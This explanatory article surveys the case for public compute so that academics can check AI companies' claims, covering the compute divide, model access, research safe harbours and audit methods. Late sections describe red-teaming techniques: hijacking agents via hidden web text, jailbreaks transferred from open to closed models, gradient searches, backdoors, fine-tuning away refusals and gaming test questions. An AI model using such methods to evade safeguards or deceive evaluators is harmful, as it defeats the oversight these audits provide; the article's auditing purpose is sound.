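# Public Compute for Academics Who Independently Evaluate Large AI Systems

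## What it takes to test a large AI model, and who can do it

Public compute for AI evaluation is a policy proposal for governments to pay for computing power so that university researchers can check companies' claims about their large AI systems. "Compute" means the computing power used to train, run or test these systems. Most of it comes from graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Miles Brundage and co-authors recommended public funding for this purpose in an April 2020 report. How much the funding would help depends on the claim, because checking some claims requires a supercomputer, while others can be checked in an afternoon.

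DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese company, made claims of both sorts in its technical report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds). The company wrote that the model trails the frontier (the most capable models at the time) by about three to six months on standard reasoning tests. It also reported that it trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, which are fragments of text about three quarters of an English word long. When the model already has a million tokens of text to take into account, DeepSeek reported, each new token requires 27% of the computation that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needed.

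An outsider can check the claim about reasoning by asking the model questions. Checking the claim about efficiency requires a copy of the model on a machine the outsider controls. To find out whether training on 33 trillion tokens produces such a model, someone would have to train it again.

### Asking questions through an API

In this field, an API is a connection through which outsiders send requests to a model that runs on its owner's machines. The owner supplies the compute and charges by the token. Researchers call this black-box access because they see the model's outputs but not its parameters, internal activity or training data.

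An evaluation of this kind needs very little hardware, but it needs good questions with answers that the tester trusts. Preferably, the questions have never appeared online, because a model may have been trained on a public test. Writing the questions and marking the model's answers takes people who know the subject.

Agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks, are harder to test. The software that gives an agent its tools, memory and instructions is called its scaffold, and the agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. If an outside tester gets a lower score than the company did, a poorly built scaffold may be the reason, so the tester needs engineers who can build a good one.

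The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran its own comparison and put V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). That is longer than the lag DeepSeek estimated, but the two used different tests. DeepSeek based its estimate on reasoning tests, on which V4-Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. CAISI combined benchmarks from five domains into one scale, on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. Both results could be correct if V4-Pro had caught up faster in reasoning than in other work, so CAISI's finding doesn't prove that DeepSeek misreported anything. It does show how much the estimate depends on the choice of tests, which is a good reason for someone other than the company to choose them.

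An evaluator with API access can establish how a model answered a particular set of questions on a particular day. One harmful answer disproves the claim that a model always refuses harmful requests, though no number of refusals would prove it. API access reveals almost nothing about the model's size or training data, and the owner can change the model between tests. Outsiders also cannot check some performance claims. For example, DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an internal evaluation of agent work, but an outsider cannot repeat that evaluation without the company's tasks.

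### Running the model on one's own machines

V4-Pro is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters. Testers who run the downloaded model have to supply the compute, which is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour.

*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes what this took for the smaller model in the same series, which has 284 billion parameters. The engineers ran it on a single server with four AMD accelerators, chips that do the same job as Nvidia's GPUs. Handling 32 requests at once, the server generated about 1,040 tokens a second. If a test has 1,000 questions and the model generates 10,000 tokens on each, most of them reasoning before the answer, the server would produce those 10 million tokens in under three hours, using about eleven GPU-hours.

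Memory is the tighter limit. DeepSeek stores most of the parameters in four bits (half a byte) each, so V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters fill at least 800 gigabytes, while the accelerators in that server hold roughly 500. Running the model also takes skill. The paper's subtitle lists "correctness recovery" before performance, and the engineers evidently had to work to get correct answers out of the hardware. They did not certify the model's speed or quality at a full context of one million tokens, the setting on which DeepSeek bases its efficiency claim.

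A researcher who has a model's parameters can measure how much computation the model uses, look at its internal activity while it answers, and retrain it a little to see whether its safety behaviour survives. The copy also stays fixed, so a second group can repeat the test on exactly the same model a year later. The parameters do not record how the company produced them, including the training data, the number of failed attempts, and the GPU-hours spent.

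This method can't be used on many models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, covers 95 notable models released in 2025. API access was the most common form of release, used for 45 of them.

### Repeating the training run

Replicating a model by training it again requires the training code, the data, the settings and a large block of GPUs for weeks or months. It also requires engineers. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that hardware fails during large runs and dedicated staff often have to fix it by hand, whereas PhD students in machine learning mostly work alone or in small teams.

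A university group can train a small language model with a few GPUs. The developers of Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, with better software settings, four A100s (a type of data-centre GPU) could repeat the run in 18 days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. The paper extrapolates from a few timed training steps and does not train the full model. It also covers only models whose developers had published enough detail to replicate the training. For a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, it estimates that the same four GPUs would need 170 days.

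Large models take far more compute to train. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, quotes DeepSeek's own figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips for its earlier model DeepSeek-V3. That is about 1,600 times as many as the Pythia run used.

A second training run can test an explanation, which neither of the cheaper methods does well. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a computer-vision model from 2021. Researchers at first credited its gains to its training objective. Controlled experiments showed that they had given the objective too much credit, but not until two to three years after the model's release. A second run can also test a company's claim about how much compute it used. If an outsider follows the published recipe and gets an equally good model from the same number of GPU-hours, the company's figure was at least achievable,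 though the company may have left out several failed runs. However, a second run produces a new model, whose behaviour is only weak evidence about whether the original is safe.

Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source code. Without the original code, a university could attempt a similar training run but could not repeat the original, even with unlimited GPUs.

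### How wide the gap in computing power is

Researchers call the gap in computing resources between companies and universities the compute divide. Besiroglu and colleagues based one of their two measures of it on a dataset of 650 notable machine-learning models, from which they kept the 25% of models that used the most compute in each period. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. A model could count as notable for its citations, its historical importance or an advance on the state of the art. The researchers dropped wide use as a criterion because it would have favoured companies, which already have customers.

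They also compared the hardware reported in papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Groups with an industry author reported equipment about five times as powerful as that of other groups. This figure is less reliable because it compares the chips' theoretical peak speed rather than the compute used, and it counts a university team with one industry co-author as industry. The sample is also unclear, because the chart refers to 2,333 papers while the methods section describes a random draw of 519, with training compute for only 109.

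Newer figures show an even larger lead for industry. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the notable models of 2025 to industry, five to collaborations between industry and academia, and one to academia alone. This count includes notable models of every size, so it does not continue the earlier series that fell from 65% to 10%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in its dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, but companies publish less about their systems than public bodies do, so the figures probably understate the shift.

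OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and academics can rent too, so they can use more chips than they own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the leading developers can use, measured as the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would provide it. For OpenAI, the estimate for December 2025 is 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, up from about 103,000 two years earlier. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers and half to research and training.

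Harvard's Kempner Institute has one of the largest academic clusters in the United States, with 1,144 GPUs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Its standard rules allow each user 16 GPUs at a time and each account 96. OpenAI's estimated capacity is about 1,500 times that of the whole cluster, even if every Kempner GPU is counted as an H100, which not all are. Most academics have far less. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics in April 2024 and found that a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and that 85% had no budget for renting more. The sample was small and recruited partly by word of mouth, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on the survey in November 2026.

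Dividing DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours by each of these allotments gives a sense of the distances involved.

| Computing power | Time to supply 2.788 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| 4 GPUs (typical academic, Khandelwal and colleagues) | about 80 years |
| 16 GPUs (one Kempner user) | about 20 years |
| 96 GPUs (one Kempner account) | about 3.3 years |
| 1,144 GPUs (the whole Kempner cluster) | about 100 days |
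| 1.74 million H100-equivalents (OpenAI, December 2025) | about 1.6 hours |

The last row of the table shows capacity, not a feasible schedule. The table treats all chips as equal, and nobody could spread a single training run over 1.74 million of them.

Compute may matter less to researchers than such numbers suggest. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, with no strong difference between academia and industry. But only about one paper in six gave a GPU count, and when the researchers asked authors directly, nearly half reported more GPUs than their papers did. Accepted papers also show only the work that researchers were able to do. Two thirds of the academics whom Khandelwal and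 colleagues surveyed rated their satisfaction with their clusters at three out of five or lower, and most wanted to run more expensive experiments.

Hao and colleagues found significantly higher GPU use in studies that trained models from scratch than in studies that adapted or ran existing ones. Unequal access to GPUs is an overwhelming problem for replication but barely matters for querying a model through an API, where the obstacle is the cost. For open-weight models, it depends on how much memory the model needs. Four GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold V4-Flash but not V4-Pro, while the sixteen that one Kempner user is allowed can hold either. Public programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) could give more researchers enough GPU memory for the larger models. NAIRR's pilot supported about 900 research teams and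 educators. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes AIRR as a suite of supercomputers for academia, industry and the public sector.

People disagree about whether governments should fund computing power for academics who test large AI models. Brundage and his co-authors argued that they should, so that academics can check what companies claim. Others reply that the main shortage is access to the models, because extra GPUs do not give researchers access to a model whose owner keeps the parameters private. Some critics argue that public compute even makes researchers more dependent on the companies they are supposed to test. Still others would fund specialist evaluators before universities, arguing that these evaluators already have the engineers and the working relationships with developers.

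## The case for public compute as a check on company claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) makes ten recommendations, the last of which is public compute for academics. Its 59 authors came from universities, think tanks and technology companies, and Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time. Many AI developers had published ethical principles by then, but the principles were not binding, and outsiders had little means of telling whether a company followed them. The paper calls for companies to make claims that outsiders can test, particularly about safety, security, fairness and privacy. It compares this to air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws and institutions behind it rather than the manufacturer's advertising about safety.

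They meant compute to work alongside their other recommendations, which include third-party audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

### The problem, the recommendation and four uses

Brundage and colleagues argue that academics have too little computing power to scrutinise companies' technical claims, especially about systems that take a lot of compute. Many academics had also left for company laboratories, partly for the computing power, which left fewer people outside to do the checking. Brundage and colleagues did note exceptions, since some university groups had generous support and the US Department of Energy ran the fastest supercomputer in the world.

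*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended that government funding bodies "substantially increase" spending on computing power for academics, so that they can verify what companies claim. Governments could negotiate a bulk price for rented machines and give academics credits to use them, or they could build their own facilities. The paper did not settle how much compute academics need, on what terms they should get it, or how to avoid depending too heavily on one supplier. OpenAI repeated the recommendation in its summary, *Improving verifiability*. *Future of compute review*, a submission of evidence to a UK government review, also argued that more academic compute would improve the scrutiny of commercial research.

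One of the four suggested uses of the compute was for academics to build open alternatives to commercial systems. In 2020 most AI researchers published their methods, so a university that wanted to reproduce a commercial model often lacked only the computing power. This is less true now that most developers keep their training code private. Companies such as DeepSeek also give away the parameters of very large models, which meets part of the need for open alternatives at no public expense.

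With public compute, academics could also examine commercial models more closely. Brundage and colleagues accepted that testers can query a model remotely without much compute of their own, but argued that a local copy would make testing easier and might reveal problems that remote testing misses. Some language models were already too large to run on a single computer in 2020, so a tester would need several computers as well as the model's parameters.

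Another use for the compute was to test AI with AI. In an adaptive test, one model writes a question, reads the answer from the model under test, and uses that answer to choose the next question, perhaps many thousands of times. This can find failures that a fixed list of questions would miss, and it needs more compute as the number of attempts grows. The paper said that complex systems might make this kind of testing necessary. Universities are well suited to it because the model asking the questions can run on their machines while the model under test stays on the company's.

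Finally, academics could check how much compute a system takes to train by training it again. The paper noted that this would be hard without better bookkeeping. Developers had no standard way to count compute. They used different chips and different levels of arithmetic precision, and often started from models that someone else had already trained. A university that repeated a training run might not know which number it was trying to match. In a separate recommendation, the paper therefore asked at least one company to account for the compute in a single project in great detail. It added that such figures could also help an auditor. If a company owns far more computing power than its reported projects use, the auditor can ask what the rest is used for.

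### Why the money should be public

Companies already gave academics free computing time in 2020, and Brundage and colleagues welcomed it. But they wrote in a footnote that academics cannot rely on such donations in the long term, because the size of a donation programme is likely to rise and fall with the fortunes of the company behind it. The footnote does not cover whether donations also make researchers reluctant to criticise the donor.

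Current programmes partly justify the worry. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes the terms on which several companies support outside researchers. Amazon's cloud business grants research credits for twelve months, after which researchers must compete for them again. Google's cloud credits also expire at the end of each cycle. Researchers who want to test a model every time its owner changes it may therefore run out of funding between versions.

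Public programmes end as well. *After the Award* (2026), a survey of schemes offering academics AI models or computing time, found three that had already passed their deadlines. Two were Anthropic's and the third was a pilot within the UK's public AI Research Resource. Allen and Taufer note that the US federal award behind ACCESS, which allocates time on research computers, runs out in 2027. But a government has no commercial reason to cut public funding when a test embarrasses an AI company or when the company has a bad year.

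### The argument, premise by premise

Brundage and colleagues did not lay out their case as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. Companies' claims about their AI systems matter to the public, and the companies have a financial interest in being believed.
2. Some of these claims take a lot of compute to check.
3. Academics do not have that much compute.
4. Academics have no financial stake in the answer, and they publish what they find.
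5. Academics who had the compute would use it to check the claims.

If all five are true, giving academics more compute would produce more independent checks. That alone does not justify the recommendation, because governments could spend the money on something else. The paper acknowledges in another footnote that the programme might be expensive and that funders should weigh its benefits against other uses of public money, but it does not estimate the value of either.

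Few people in this debate dispute that company claims matter or that companies have a stake in them. Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that companies have strong enough reasons to look for flaws in their own models, though they acknowledge that a model that works better sells better. Customers and regulators understand the risks of AI poorly, so the market does not reliably reward safety. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, affect everyone but do the company little damage. A company that spends months on testing may also lose the market to a faster rival.

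The gap in compute between companies and universities is well documented, but universities are also short of engineers. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper led by researchers at Anthropic, supports public compute for academics but adds that universities would have to hire and keep engineers who might otherwise go to industry. A grant that pays only for GPU-hours would not solve this staffing shortage.

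The premise that checking takes a lot of compute is much more contentious. It is the main target of those who say that access to models matters more than compute. Brundage and colleagues had already conceded some of this argument, noting that training a model takes more compute than running it, so a checker may not need anything like the developer's resources. But they argued that large models were becoming expensive even to run and that a tester might have to run one many times. In the end they assumed that more compute would help, "while recognizing that this may not always be true in particular cases."

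Testing a model can cost far less than training it. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, 2022) estimates the cost of a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. It assumes that the researchers sent at most 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each and received answers of the same length. At OpenAI's price of six cents per thousand tokens, those 400,000 tokens would have cost $24, compared with an estimated $4.6 million to train GPT-3.

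Even so, small models are a poor substitute for large ones. The Anthropic-led paper compared language models of different sizes with COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that US courts have used, at predicting whether defendants would reoffend. COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants 1.92 times as often as for white defendants. In the language models, this ratio began to rise at about 12 billion parameters and reached 2.21 at 52 billion when the prompt mentioned race. The largest language models that anyone could download for free at the time had between 6 and 20 billion parameters, so a researcher who had only those would have seen little of the effect. The paper warns that the court data contain errors, and the result comes from a single task, but it suggests that academics need to work with large models. It doesn't show that they need to train them, since anyone with access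 to the 52-billion-parameter model could have run the same test.

A more recent paper, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), measures how far compute can make up for a lack of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the target model each probe could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was (their measure of compute). In one task, the probes estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, and extra queries and compute helped more than extra access. In another, the probes had to detect whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input, and access to the model's internal activity was decisive.

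The third task was to detect lies told by language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues found that a little internal access was crucial, but more added little. When the probes were tested on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, further access did not always help, but more compute did. So a tester can sometimes make up for poor access with compute. However, the largest probe had only about 200,000 parameters, small enough for a laptop, so a government cannot use these results to decide whether to buy a supercomputer.

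Three of the 2020 report's authors later put more weight on access to models. With two others, they wrote *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2023), which still supported a national computing resource but said that the goal of scrutinising leading models "may be more directly achieved" by giving academics access to models that companies have already trained.

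Brundage and colleagues offered the least support for the last premise, that academics with compute would use it to check companies' claims. They conceded in their conclusion that verifiable claims may go unchecked because consumers, citizens and politicians may not ask for verification. They also cautioned that narrow claims are easier to check than the broad ones the public cares about. A university may be able to confirm a score on a safety test, for example, but not that a system is safe. And even if a check proves a company wrong, the people harmed may lack the power to make the company change the system.

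Academics also have little career incentive to confirm a company's figures. Besiroglu and colleagues observe that academics largely pursue novelty and prestige, and such a study offers little of either. But academics do study large models when they can get them. Google released the language model BERT in 2018 for anyone to download. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers at the NeurIPS conference that studied BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the total. Many of those papers used BERT to develop something new rather than to check Google's claims about it. The model's release started this work without any grant of computing time.

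People who would fund specialist evaluators before universities mostly dispute this premise, since a specialist's job is to do the checking. Brundage has moved somewhat towards their view. In January 2026 he founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for private auditors, some commercial and some nonprofit, with access to companies' confidential information. None of its eight recommended next steps is to give universities more compute. His emphasis has changed more than his position, because the first recommendation in 2020 was already to look into third-party auditing.

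### Whether academics check at arm's length

The remaining premise is that academics are disinterested and publish what they find. Critics who fear that public compute would deepen researchers' dependence on the companies reject the claim that academics are disinterested, since governments often buy computing time from the same firms. Besiroglu and colleagues offer the fullest defence of the premise, though Besiroglu also co-wrote the 2020 report, so the two sources are not entirely independent. They argue that academics, especially tenured ones, can criticise a technology from a distance that a company's employees do not have. Their example is a well-known critique of large language models by Emily Bender and co-authors, some of whom worked at Google. They cite a press report that one of the Google employees lost their job over the paper.

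They also argue that academics are more likely to publish work on the risks and limits of their own models, whereas a company may hold such work back to protect its reputation or trade secrets. They did not measure this directly, but they looked at how often researchers release their code as evidence of openness. In a random sample of 565 NeurIPS papers, they found 94 that presented a new machine-learning model, and 69 of those (73%) had code available.

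About 81% of all-academic teams released their code. The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to see how the odds of release changed with the share of authors from industry, controlling for the number of authors and the year of publication. The odds for a paper written wholly by industry authors were about 22% of those for an all-academic paper. Given the 81% rate for academic teams, this implies a rate of about 49% for industry teams, or about 32 percentage points lower.

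The sample is too small to show how large the difference is, because only 25 of the 94 papers came without code. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 62 points. Academics could therefore be anywhere from slightly more open than companies to far more open.

Even with a larger sample, code release would only show how researchers treat their own work, while the case for public compute depends on how they would treat someone else's. A group can be very open with its code and never test a company's model. The figures do support the weaker point that if academics did check a company's claims, others would be more likely to be able to repeat the check.

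### What a fixed budget could buy

The 2022 Anthropic-led paper described the cost of public compute as modest by the standards of big science. It estimated that training a leading model cost between $1 million and $10 million, compared with $5 billion to build the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The training estimate was out of date within two years, when Besiroglu and colleagues wrote of costs above tens of millions of dollars.

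Training a model the size of Gopher, a language model that DeepMind developed in 2021, cost an estimated $9.5 million. Anderljung and colleagues calculated that the same money would have given each of the roughly 19,000 AI doctoral students in the United States $500 to spend, five times their upper estimate for the GPT-3 bias study. A government that wants to test companies' claims therefore has to choose between a few replications and a very large number of cheaper tests. Brundage and colleagues included both among their four uses but did not say which should come first.

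### The risk of spreading dangerous capabilities

Some people object that public compute could do harm. A cluster large enough to reproduce a powerful commercial model is also large enough to train a dangerous one, such as a model that writes convincing disinformation in bulk. Academics are attractive as checkers because they work openly, but this openness increases the danger, since nobody can recall a model's parameters once a university has published them. The risk also grows with time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an "access effect," in which more people can reproduce a given capability as better chips and training methods reduce the compute it requires. An allotment that is harmless today may be enough in some years to train a model that only a few companies can build now.

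The Anthropic-led paper addresses this objection in a footnote and finds the added risk small. It argues that commercial incentives are already increasing the number of companies that build large models, and that academics have much less reason to put theirs on the market. On balance, it favors having academia as a counterweight to industry. The access effect partly supports this argument, because if capabilities spread anyway, university clusters add only a little to the spread. University clusters are also so much smaller than company ones that academics would seldom be the first to reach a dangerous capability. But the footnote deals mainly with commercial use, and a model can do damage without anyone selling it.

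Governments could instead attach conditions to the compute. Besiroglu and colleagues would favour work that industry is likely to neglect, including scrutiny of large models and research on safety and security. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) proposed tiered access for the American programme. Researchers who wanted a little compute would describe their plans, sign a code of conduct and accept occasional spot checks. Those who wanted a lot would go through a longer review, follow rules on how they could publish and use the model, and might have to let outside auditors or red teams examine it. Heim and Anderljung suggested setting the thresholds as a fraction of the compute used to train the most advanced models. Whittlestone and colleagues urged the UK to adopt a similar system.

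Heim and Anderljung based the tiers on the amount of compute because a project's stated purpose is a poor guide to what people may later do with the result. They cite an AI tool for discovering drugs that someone could repurpose to design toxic substances. Reserving compute for scrutiny has a similar weakness, because a university that retrains a company's model to check the company's claims ends up with a working model of the same kind, however good its intentions. Tiers can govern what happens to that model afterwards, but they require the most paperwork for replication, the kind of check that most needs public compute.

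Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane preferred to avoid most of the retraining by giving academics access to models that companies had already trained. They proposed that the US National AI Research Resource set up an API for this, which academics would use their public compute budgets to access. The operators could monitor for suspicious use and ask researchers to apply separately for the models most open to abuse. The resource could also host models that academics had trained with public compute, so that others could study them without downloading the parameters. Researchers could go beyond ordinary black-box access by fine-tuning models through the API, and in time perhaps by analysing their internal workings remotely.

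Such a scheme would be cheaper and safer than providing compute for large training runs, but it could not establish how much compute a company had used. It would also require the companies' consent. Anderljung and colleagues expected that obtaining the models would be the hardest part. They suggested that companies might take part for payment or to win public trust, and did not propose compelling them to do so.

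## The view that access to models matters more than compute

Some researchers think that lack of access to models limits independent testing more than lack of computing power does, because the owner of a closed model decides who may test it. Even a university with many GPUs can only query a closed model through its API, and the company decides what researchers may ask, how many requests they may send, and whether to keep their account open. On this view, compute is useful, but a government that pays for it first will get few extra tests of the most important models.

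Government testers have the same problem. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports in September that the two companies might not let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examine their new ones. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute kept some access, and in December it published tests of two OpenAI models with their safeguards off, which requires the company's help. But it can test closed models this way only while the companies agree.

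### Terms of service, suspensions and safe harbours

Most large AI companies' terms of service forbid things that a safety tester has to do, such as getting a model to produce hate speech or bypassing its safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, did so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its model plagiarised existing images. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is hard if the company also blocks the researcher's credit card and email address.

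Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers, so it is hard to tell how common suspensions were. They also acknowledged that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The companies' written policies are easier to check. Of the seven companies they compared, only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

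Even rare suspensions may put researchers off, because losing an account would also stop their other work with the same model. In informal conversations with colleagues, Longpre and his co-authors learned of testers who chose milder attacks or told only close contacts what they had found. These conversations included only people who had gone ahead with safety research, not those whom the rules had deterred completely, so the real effect could be larger.

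Companies also suspend people by mistake. *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a security researcher who used OpenAI's models to analyse the software in their own Samsung television. In October OpenAI closed the researcher's account, which held about $500 of credit, for "cyber abuse." It restored the account 11 days later and apologised, and an OpenAI researcher said the line between acceptable and unacceptable use was hard to draw. The security researcher was not testing OpenAI's models, and an evaluator who asks a model for dangerous material to see whether it refuses would look much more like an attacker.

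Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. Those rules typically require testers to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Without such a promise, a company might sue under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks. Under the proposal, the company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. Malicious users would not be protected by claiming to be researchers, because protection would depend on what they did. A company's promise could not prevent a criminal prosecution,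 so the government would also need to protect testers who, for example, ask a model for illegal images.

The second promise, a technical safe harbour, is to keep good-faith testers' accounts open. This is harder because the company has to distinguish testers from attackers, whose requests may look the same. Longpre and his co-authors suggested that universities or NAIRR could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Alternatively, a company could commit to a transparent appeals process, preferably with independent reviewers, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended.

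Companies have since done more to protect researchers from lawsuits than from account suspensions. OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading a draft of the proposal, and in 2024 it promised on the bug-reporting site Bugcrowd to protect "model issues research" that followed its policy. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agree not to sue good-faith testers and exempt them from any terms of service that would interfere with the research. The statement doesn't mention account suspensions, though waiving those terms would make a suspension harder to justify.

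Adopting the statement is voluntary. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI selects a network of testers from applicants and commissions work from them, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year. In its policy, Anthropic says researchers have a right to publish but asks them to notify the company before disclosing a vulnerability.

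Payments for finding flaws have also expanded. OpenAI (2026) started a Safety Bug Bounty in March, which covers cases such as hidden text on a web page that takes control of a user's AI agent. The attack must work at least half the time. The public programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, although OpenAI sometimes invites researchers to look for particular kinds in private. That exclusion covers much of what a tester would do to check a claim that a model refuses harmful requests.

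Researchers who find a flaw may not know where to report it. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about existing channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, which matters to researchers worried about losing their accounts. With help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they built a form that can send one report to several developers at once.

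There is still no general protection against suspension. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, noted that the US Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. Brundage and colleagues again called for safe harbours covering both lawsuits and account suspensions in *Frontier AI Auditing*, their 2026 proposal for private auditors. They pointed out that companies could promise both protections in their contracts without waiting for legislation.

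### What black-box access hides

Even a tester whose account is secure sees only the model's outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this leaves many faults undiscovered. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They also can't tell whether a chatbot didn't explain how to make a poison because the model refused or because a filter blocked its answer. The difference matters because someone who gets past the filter may get the instructions from the model.

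A company that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

White-box access lets a tester see a model's parameters and internal activity and retrain it. One advantage is that the tester can search faster for inputs that make the model fail. The tester chooses a measure of failure, such as the probability that the model starts to comply with a harmful request, and calculates the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would raise or lower that probability. The tester then changes the input accordingly and repeats the process. With black-box access, the tester has to guess, or estimate the gradient from many queries.

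This works best on images, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. For language models, researchers use approximations or alter the model's internal activity directly. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box searches on open models. The attackers found prompts that worked on a model they could download, then tried the same prompts on the closed ones.

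Testers can also retrain a model slightly to uncover abilities that don't show in normal use. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains. Researchers have removed the refusals almost entirely by training on a small number of harmful examples. A tester who can do this learns what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what a customer could do if the company sells retraining as a service.

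Looking inside a model can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and his co-authors give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the answers it gives self-described conservatives and liberals, but finding no difference in a few hundred conversations is only weak evidence about the rest. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the model's internal activity. If the classifier can't do it, the model may not track the user's politics at all. However, the classifier may be too weak to find the pattern, and Casper's team acknowledges that such methods are still imperfect.

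Some faults are easier to find in a company's records than in the model. Casper and his co-authors call access to training data, source code, internal test results and similar information "outside-the-box access". Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful material and child sexual abuse images that others had missed. Records can also save auditors time, since the company may have spent months finding settings for retraining that they would otherwise have to rediscover.

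*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit, because it provides evidence about how the actual system behaves. The same black-box test also works on models with very different designs, and black-box access carries less risk of a leak than deeper access. The case for deeper access also depends on the question, as Goyal, Cen and Ho found when they compared access with compute. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot gives accurate voting advice has little reason to look at its gradients.

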